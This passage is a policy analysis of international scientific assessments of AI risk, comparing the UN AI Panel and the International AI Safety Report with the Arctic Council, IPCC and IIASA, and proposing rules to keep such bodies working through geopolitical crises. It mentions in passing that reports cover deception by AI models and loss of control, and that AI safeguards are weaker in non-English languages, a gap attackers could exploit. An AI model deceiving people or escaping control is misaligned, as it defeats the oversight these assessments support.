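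Suppose, with invented figures, that each assessment has a 20 percent chance of collapsing over the next few years. If the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Now suppose that an event with a 10 percent chance of happening would bring down both. To keep each assessment's total risk at 20 percent, its chance of collapsing when that event does not happen must be about 11 percent. The chance of losing both is then

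0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

The danger to each assessment is the same as before, but the chance of losing both has almost tripled.

The UN AI Panel would probably cope better with losing him, because it has a second co-chair and can have up to three vice-chairs. The AI Safety Report's procedures give the chair the final say on everything, so its governments and secretariat should name a deputy, preferably someone with no role at the UN.

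### Carnegie's proposal for two reports

The Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on these questions in July 2024, before the UN created its panel. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded that no single body could be fast, expert and acceptable to the whole world. Bringing in more governments slows the work, and covering every country's concerns makes a report less coherent. Relying on peer-reviewed research excludes much of what companies know.

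They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, with a different host. Governments might endorse the second report's questions but would not control its findings.

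The host of the scientists' report would need competence, independence from any one government or company, and broad membership. It would also need what Pouget and colleagues call robustness, the ability to keep working through its members' political and commercial disputes. They rated three candidates:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
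| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings as first impressions. They thought the network was robust because it was small and technical, which made dramatic disagreements unlikely. That rating now looks too generous, because the American institute has since taken on the job of promoting US dominance in standards. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) also reported in November that the institute had no head and was moving closer to the White House.

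The OECD has long experience producing yearly technical reports, but it works by consensus among 38 mostly rich countries, and China is only a partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, has American, Chinese and Russian members, so it would probably be the easiest host for rivals to accept. But much of its funding is tied to individual projects, and it might have less influence over companies than a government institute.

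The UN then did almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had advised. They had warned against a purely scientific UN process, which they thought would treat AI risks less thoroughly without winning over governments. They also doubted that the UN's radiation committee, whose reports governments review but do not approve, was a good model for AI. The General Assembly created a panel whose text governments neither approve nor formally review. There are now two reports that scientists control and none that governments write together. The scientists' report on advanced AI has also stayed with the UK, an arrangement Pouget and colleagues had suggested only as a stopgap.

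### One authoritative body or two

A single body would make it harder for governments to choose between competing findings. If two reports disagree about a danger, each government can quote the one it prefers, and the experts are treated as just another party to the negotiations. One body would also need fewer experts. Many of the same people already work on both assessments, and a small country may struggle to send a good specialist to even one.

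With two assessment bodies, a government can leave one without losing all contact with the science. The bodies can also work at different speeds and catch each other's mistakes. Even Pouget and colleagues accepted that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

Two bodies seem better for rivals than one, but only if they are more separate than the present pair. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two bodies have a written agreement, observer seats and some shared advisers, and warned that closer ties would let trouble in one spread to the other. They also advised the UN not to rely too heavily on the independent report. The panel's July report cites the 2026 AI Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma", the idea that by the time governments have good evidence of a danger it may be too late to act. The citation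 is proper, but it adds another link between the two bodies.

The most useful change would be to move the AI Safety Report to a host outside the UK and the UN, with its own chair and budget. The British institute could still lend it technical staff.

### Two bodies that lost a major power

In 1972, scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna to study problems that both blocs shared, such as energy and pollution. Its members were academies and similar bodies, not governments. An American, Howard Raiffa, was its first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired its council.

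The Reagan administration withdrew US government support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in the early 1980s, and the National Academy of Sciences gave up the American seat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took it over with private money. Scientists at IIASA later built RAINS, a computer model for finding the cheapest cuts in sulphur emissions that would protect Europe's lakes and soils. Governments from both former Cold War blocs used it to negotiate the 1994 sulphur protocol.

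This structure helped less after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which put two countries with member organisations at war. In the 1980s the US government had stopped paying, and another American organisation could replace the funding. This time the objection was to Russia's membership itself, so a change of representative would not have resolved it, especially as the Russian Academy of Sciences depends on the state.

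The IPCC lost support from the US government in stages. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

American scientists can still take part because IPCC authors serve as experts, and both governments and accredited observer organisations can nominate them. In 2025 a group of American universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which the American Geophysical Union hosts, to nominate candidates for the next assessment. The alliance can't replace everything the government provided. Scientists in federal agencies may not get permission to take part, others need money for travel, and no university can represent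 the US government when governments approve the summary.

Both bodies kept American scientists because someone outside the government could put them forward. The UN AI Panel has a similar advantage, since its members applied through an open call and two Americans serve on it. The AI Safety Report has American writers, but only a government can fill a national seat on its Expert Advisory Panel. If a government declined to fill its seat, the organisers could invite its national academy to send an observer. The observer could explain the findings to officials who were willing to listen, but would not speak for the government.

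### Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from rival countries also meet without an official mandate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, among them Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2025 they met in Shanghai and issued a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. They asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

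A few months earlier, a conference in Singapore had led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had American and Chinese contributors. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* quotes a speaker who praised the consensus as an example of what countries without frontier developers can contribute. The foundation Globethics runs a broader unofficial dialogue that emphasizes developing countries.

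*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025–26 student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, surveyed and interviewed experts about what such informal diplomacy could achieve. The experts thought cooperation was most feasible on training and other help for countries with little expertise, on reporting incidents, and on agreeing a common list of risks. None of these requires a country to reveal sensitive technical details. The experts trusted academics and civil society most and companies least, but thought academics and civil society had little power over outcomes.

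Unofficial meetings are easier to keep going in a crisis because nobody at them represents a government, so attending is less of a concession. Participants can also test wording that an official panel might use later. But a joint statement from such a meeting is not an assessment, because nobody has to review the evidence systematically or answer critics. The meetings are also partly dependent on governments, since a scientist at a state laboratory may need permission to travel.

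### Rules to agree before a crisis

In the Arctic Council, every step back towards cooperation needed fresh talks, and any step could look like a concession to Russia. Rules that already exist are easier to follow because nobody has to propose them in the middle of a quarrel. An AI assessment could adopt these six:

- *Written work by default.* If members can't meet, the secretariat moves the work to writing and video within two weeks, without a vote. It limits how much it sends out at once and gives at least three weeks for replies, because the Arctic's Indigenous organisations struggled with large bundles of documents at short notice.
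- *Approval unless someone objects by a date.* The secretariat circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes final if nobody objects.
- *Expert meetings that continue.* If diplomats stop meeting, the experts carry on and publish on the planned date. Anyone who can't enter the host country joins by video.
- *Pooled funding.* Donors pay into a common fund, and none provides more than a fifth of the budget. A reserve covers a year's costs.
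- *Copies in several places.* Institutions in at least three countries, not all of them allies, hold the drafts, reviewers' comments and source documents. Matching digital fingerprints show that nobody has altered a copy.
- *A set way to return.* A government or expert who left can come back by giving written notice. They get their old rights back and have 90 days to comment on anything published in their absence.

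Arctic working groups have used the deadline rule for years, and Balton and Haig recommend it for more kinds of decision. The rule keeps a member's silence from holding up a decision, but a single objection still stops one in the Arctic Council, so the rule could not have saved the workshop that Russia blocked in 2025. An AI assessment should therefore let its authors publish over an objection and print the reason for the objection.

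Suppose a secretariat costs $5 million a year and the funding rule lets its largest donor give up to $1 million. If a donor giving that much left, a $5 million reserve could fill the gap for five years. If one donor had paid the whole cost, the same reserve would last only one year.

The return rule matters most for rivals. The seven Western members of the Arctic Council still resist meeting Russian experts in person, partly because they would have to permit it and take the blame. A right to return would spare them that decision. It could also make leaving too easy, since a government could walk out before an awkward finding and come back once the argument was over. Publishing on time even when a government is absent would remove most of the incentive to do this.

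The UN AI Panel could itself adopt the rules on written work, deadlines and expert meetings, since governments left it to write its own procedures. Funding requires the donors' agreement. Only the General Assembly can change members' terms, so the September 2027 review is the obvious occasion to do it. For the AI Safety Report, the chair and the advisory panel could amend the procedures before the next edition.

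### If a leading power refuses to take part

The United States is already close to this case. When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, the American delegate called their selection non-transparent and said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, Inquirer Plus reported.

Under the rules, one government's refusal does not stop the experts from meeting, and the two American members could stay. The United States is not among the panel's named donors, so it has no donation to withdraw. A later administration could return by giving notice, without asking other governments to forgive anything. The UN could answer the complaint about selection by publishing how it scored candidates, though this would probably not change Washington's mind.

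The panel could still run short of money because it depends on the UN's existing resources. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, and by early 2026 it had fallen far behind on its payments. It could therefore weaken the panel's secretariat even without funding the panel directly. Pooled donations would help only if they paid for core staff as well as travel and events.

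The rules can't make a country share evidence. Washington could tell its developers not to answer the panel's questions, or bar foreign testers from their models, as it did in June 2026. The panel would have to report this gap in its evidence, because a longer list of dangers in Chinese open-weight models might only mean that outsiders were able to test those models. The rules also can't ensure that any American official will want to read the report.

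### If two members come close to war

Suppose American and Chinese warships exchange fire in late March 2027, about five weeks before the UN AI Panel's report is due. Both governments tell state employees to stop all contact with the other side. The panel cancels a planned meeting and sends its members the final draft, giving them three weeks to object.

Suppose the two Chinese members do not reply to the draft by the deadline, and the rule counts silence as approval. They may be afraid to answer, may have been ordered not to, or may never have received the draft. Listing them as supporters could put them in danger and would give the Chinese government good reason to call the report dishonest. The deadline rule therefore needs an exception. The report should name only the members who confirmed that they took part, and should not treat silence as approval or objection.

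The panel could still publish its report in May even if the Dialogue in New York did not take place, but few ministers would have time to read it. They would most want to know whether one side had used AI to attack the other's networks. That question would fall largely outside the panel's non-military mandate, and the evidence would be secret. One side would treat a rushed brief on the fighting as propaganda, so the panel would do better to stay with its planned subjects.

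Other rules could clash with the law. Sanctions might forbid the secretariat to pay a Chinese expert's costs, and export controls might stop it from sending technical files to an archive in Beijing. Lawyers can prepare for some of this by separating published material, which every archive could hold, from restricted test records, but a government could still pass a new law in the middle of a crisis.

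The choice of host also matters more when relations break down than when one power merely refuses to take part. UK AISI has been valuable to the AI Safety Report because it knows how frontier models work and has good contacts with the companies that build them. But in a war between the United States and China, it would belong to a close military ally of one side, and Chinese scientists might find it impossible to work with the secretariat, however fair its staff were. An office in Geneva or Singapore would have less technical knowledge in ordinary years but a better chance of keeping both sides' scientists in touch during a war.

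## Whether rival governments use shared findings, and how far the Arctic case applies to AI

A secretariat in Geneva might keep American and Chinese scientists in touch during a war, but that would achieve little if their governments ignored the science in peacetime. The AI assessments seem to have changed how some officials sort and describe risks, but there is little sign that they have affected what the two governments are willing to do together.

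### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

The first full edition of the AI Safety Report was ready for the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's director of science policy, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and the UK refused. The refusals are weak evidence of what either government thought of the science, since the UK was hosting the report's secretariat at the time.

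The second edition came out about two weeks before the New Delhi summit of February 2026. SpaceDaily reported that Kratsios said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered "AI sovereignty" as the alternative. Common Dreams reported that Guterres promoted the new UN AI Panel at the summit and said that policy "cannot be built on guesswork".

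Kratsios objected to international rules, and the AI Safety Report doesn't recommend any. The United States had still declined to back the report, so leaving out policy advice was not enough to win American support.

### The UN AI Panel meets the governments

The panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, before their report came out. No American spoke, and the governments that did speak wanted incompatible things from the report, as UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) shows. The bloc of 134 developing countries asked for "concrete and actionable recommendations", but India, a member of the bloc, warned the panel against "policy prescription". Russia wanted a politically neutral text that covered only non-military AI.

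Bengio replied that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. He also said the members had agreed in Madrid in April that each of them could read the finished text and have any disagreement stated at the end. The July report does not mention this procedure. No one, including the American, Chinese and Russian members, recorded a disagreement, which is better evidence of agreement than the report's phrase "broad consensus". But Ressa explained that the members had reached agreement by building "toward the center", and she said the result expressed the minimum of their concern.

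The panel presented the report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. More than 170 countries and 4,200 participants attended, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). As an example of the findings, Ressa told ministers that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

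Seven members then spoke for the panel's working groups. Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, presented the findings on governance and reliability. According to the interpreter's English in UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, he praised open-source AI and cited China's work with the UN as an example of helping developing countries. Both points are defensible, but a delegate who already doubted that members speak only for themselves would have noticed them.

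The EU said the next day that the findings had already contributed to the Dialogue, and Ireland welcomed the report. Ministers from Chile, Rwanda and Singapore described their national plans without mentioning the report, according to UN Transcripts' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

### China's response

China supports the panel and wants more from it. At the June briefing, its delegate asked for practical recommendations, scientific neutrality and the open sourcing of AI technology, and warned against an AI "Iron curtain". In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide called the UN the main channel for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The summary of his remarks in *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions none of the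 panel's findings.

Later that month President Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of AI governance at a conference in Shanghai, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, where participants noted that the new organisation had no Western members and few African ones.

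They also said that the AI Safety Report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how China tracks these risks. This would be the clearest sign so far that one of the two rivals is using a shared assessment. But the remarks are anonymous, and the summary does not name the law. Adopting a classification also requires very little of a government.

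### The American response

The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 opposed letting international bodies write the rules for AI. In June 2026 a State Department official again opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). Under this position, the United States could still share reports of accidents or attacks without accepting a UN rule.

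The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke mostly about adopting AI and spreading American technology and did not mention the panel. She said industry is closely aware of the state and direction of AI, and "Government is not." The panel had reported much the same problem and called for independent testing, but Strickland concluded that governments should rely on voluntary cooperation with companies.

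American lawmakers have used the AI Safety Report at the state level. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, includes public reporting of incidents in four categories of risk. According to Tanner and colleagues, these provisions draw on the AI Safety Report and on a study for the state. Because several leading developers are based in California, an assessment can affect American companies even when the federal government ignores it.

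Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have published a detailed reply to the UN AI Panel's findings by early December 2026.

### What developing countries ask for

Countries outside the rivalry made most of the speeches in June, and they mainly wanted help with using and checking AI. Uganda said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Morocco asked the panel to report on AI's contribution to development as well as its risks, and pointed out that some countries have hardly any data. Bangladesh raised the threat to jobs in garment-making, freelancing and outsourced office work. In Geneva, Indonesia described its position as "capacity before compliance".

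A scientific assessment can meet some of these requests better than others. A panel can report which tests work in a language with little training data, but it can't supply computers or money. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists help with evaluations, standards for buying AI and incident reporting among developing countries' needs, and an assessment could provide evidence for all three. Access to the meetings is a more basic problem. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that African representatives in Geneva complained that visa refusals keep their experts away.

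Giving these subjects more space would probably make the panel more legitimate to most UN members, but it could also make the report less useful to the two leading powers. In the written consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel's forty experts work part-time and cannot study everything, and pages on crop forecasting do not help an official deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

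China is asking for the same things as the developing countries, so meeting those requests should make the report more relevant to Beijing. The United States would lose something from a broad scope, but the scope does not explain its absence, because it also declined to back the much narrower AI Safety Report. A larger danger is that Washington would see a report mostly about access as China's diplomatic programme.

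Some subjects matter to both groups. The joint tests by AI safety institutes found that safeguards tend to be weaker in languages other than English. Speakers of those languages are less protected, and attackers anywhere could exploit this. The panel could study such problems first and cover needs specific to developing countries in separate briefs.

### The argument that shared science helps rivals cooperate

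The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts can help distrustful governments cooperate. He studied the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed in 1975 to work together against pollution. They included Israel and several Arab states, as well as Greece and Turkey. Haas credited their cooperation to an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

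In Haas's account, officials who face a complicated problem are often unsure what their country's interests are, so they ask experts. If the experts in rival countries belong to the same network, both governments hear similar advice. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries, where they can keep pressing for the policy after ministers lose interest. He found that the governments in which marine scientists gained the most influence became the strongest supporters of the Mediterranean plan.

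The UN AI Panel partly fits Haas's description. Its members from rival states reached agreement, and several members advise governments or work for state bodies. But AI researchers disagree more about where the technology is heading than marine scientists did about sewage, and they have no common policy aim. Access to government is also uneven, since China has a nominee who advises the AI Safety Report and can take its findings back to the government, while the United States has left its seat empty.

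Shared science makes agreement easier, but governments sometimes act before experts agree. They signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University therefore goes too far in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* by calling global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI harms.

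### Three reasons to doubt it

Governments can agree on the facts and still compete. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued this in a 1991 study of international communications, including the sharing of radio frequencies. States could see that an agreement would benefit them all, but they disagreed about who should benefit most, and the more powerful states often got their way.

An example with invented figures shows when an agreed fact would matter. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race ahead with a risky kind of AI. If only one races, it gains 10 points and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each government that races also adds a chance *p* of a disaster in which both lose 100 points.

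Whatever the other does, racing improves a government's position by 10 points and adds 100 × *p* to its own expected losses. It therefore races if

100 × *p* < 10, or *p* < 10 percent

If both governments accept an assessment's finding that *p* is 5 percent, they still race. Each expects to lose 10 points, though neither would lose anything if both held back. To avoid that loss, they would need an agreement that each could check. If they accept a finding that *p* is 15 percent, each stops out of self-interest. Real governments can't calculate this so neatly, and they may disagree about the value of a lead. But the example suggests that shared findings help most when the danger outweighs the value of a lead, or when the same science makes it possible to check an agreement.

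A government can also use an assessment to delay action. The United States may have done this in 2003, when it called for finishing the Arctic climate science before drafting recommendations. This tactic is easier with AI because new models appear before researchers have finished studying the old ones. Bengio told the General Assembly that governments would not find all the evidence they wanted in the report, since much of it does not exist yet.

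Finally, governments can quote only the findings that suit them. Ressa said at the July launch that avoiding policy advice makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to UN Transcripts. Avoiding advice could also make it easy for each government to use a different part of the report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a Chinese academic reading of the report, emphasizes China's open models and the needs of the global South. But it also covers deception by AI models and loss of control, so it is at most a mild case of selective use.

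Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour:

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The findings changed the government's mind | It adopts a costly policy that it used to oppose, and its internal records cite the findings |
| It accepts the facts but competes | It prepares for the danger at home and refuses joint limits |
| It is playing for time | It asks for more research whenever a decision is near, and won't say what evidence would be enough |
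| It quotes selectively | It leaves out findings that reflect badly on its own companies or policies |

Researchers could test for selective quotation by counting how many awkward findings a government cites. Suppose a report has 20 main findings, 5 of them awkward for one government, and its officials cite 8 of the 20. If they chose at random, they would cite 2 awkward findings on average, and would miss all 5 only about 5 percent of the time. Citing none of the 5 would be suspicious, though officials might have chosen the findings closest to their own work.

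Applying the other tests requires a record of what a government wanted before the report appeared. The panel could help by asking governments in advance what evidence would change their policy on, for example, the release of model weights. A government that gave no answer and then called the evidence insufficient would appear to be stalling.

The public record does not yet show which of these explanations is right. China's use of the risk categories could be the start of the process Haas described, or convenient borrowing by officials who had already decided to regulate. Strickland's speech is consistent with a government accepting a fact and drawing its own conclusion from it. The UN AI Panel is less than a year old, so the lack of any joint American and Chinese measure is only weak evidence against Haas.

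### How the Arctic and AI compare

The Arctic Council's history suggests that rival states can keep assessing a shared problem if their experts work on terms that every government accepts. It also suggests that a political break will slow the work and damage the evidence. AI differs from the Arctic case in four ways that affect how well these lessons apply.

| Arctic | AI | Effect on the Arctic lesson |
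|---|---|---|
| Field data, mostly from public bodies | Much of the evidence is secret and belongs to companies | Changes it |
| The subject changes over years | The subject changes within months | Weakens it |
| Both sides study the problem | Both sides want to win the technology | Weakens it most |
| Seven states paused work with one | The leading power stays out by choice | Weakens the part about repairing a break |

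Arctic governments could share their own monitoring data, but an AI assessment also needs information that companies keep secret, and companies can refuse to share it even when relations between their governments are good. AI evidence is safer in one respect, because a tester who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep studying it after its developer's government withdraws. Arctic researchers had no such option when contact with Russia ended, because the field stations there could not be moved.

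The Arctic lesson applies less strongly to AI because AI changes quickly, which makes interruptions more damaging. The Arctic working groups could not take decisions with Russia for almost 18 months, but when they resumed, mercury and permafrost were still recognisably the same problems. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in 18 months. An AI assessment that stopped for that long would have to start again on much of its subject.

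Competition over AI is the main weakness in the comparison. States compete in the Arctic too, since melting ice opens shipping routes and makes oil and gas easier to reach, but measurements of mercury in seals did not help Russia or the United States get ahead of the other. A test of an AI model can show a rival which side is ahead and by how much, or where the model is weak. The Arctic case applies better to dangers that neither side could use to win, such as AI-assisted terrorism.

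The American absence also differs from the Arctic break. Russia wanted the Council's full work restored, and the other seven members wanted Russia's data and its help with rescues and oil spills, so Norway had something to negotiate with. The United States has the leading AI companies and its own testing institute, and other governments did not exclude it, so they cannot offer to readmit it. An assessment can still publish work that American states and companies use, and collect the kind of incident reports that the State Department official seemed open to.

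Defenders of the Arctic comparison can reply that the other Arctic states built that cooperation with a military rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles were patrolling under the Arctic ice when Finland approached the other Arctic governments in 1989. The scientists who traced acid rain and prepared for a nuclear test ban had started earlier, in the middle of the Cold War. Military rivalry between Washington and Beijing therefore does not rule out a shared assessment.

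The reply is weaker on two points. Arctic cooperation began as the Cold War was ending, when both sides wanted better relations. Excluding weapons also removes less of the rivalry from an AI assessment than it did from the Arctic Council's work, because the two AI powers also compete over civilian models.
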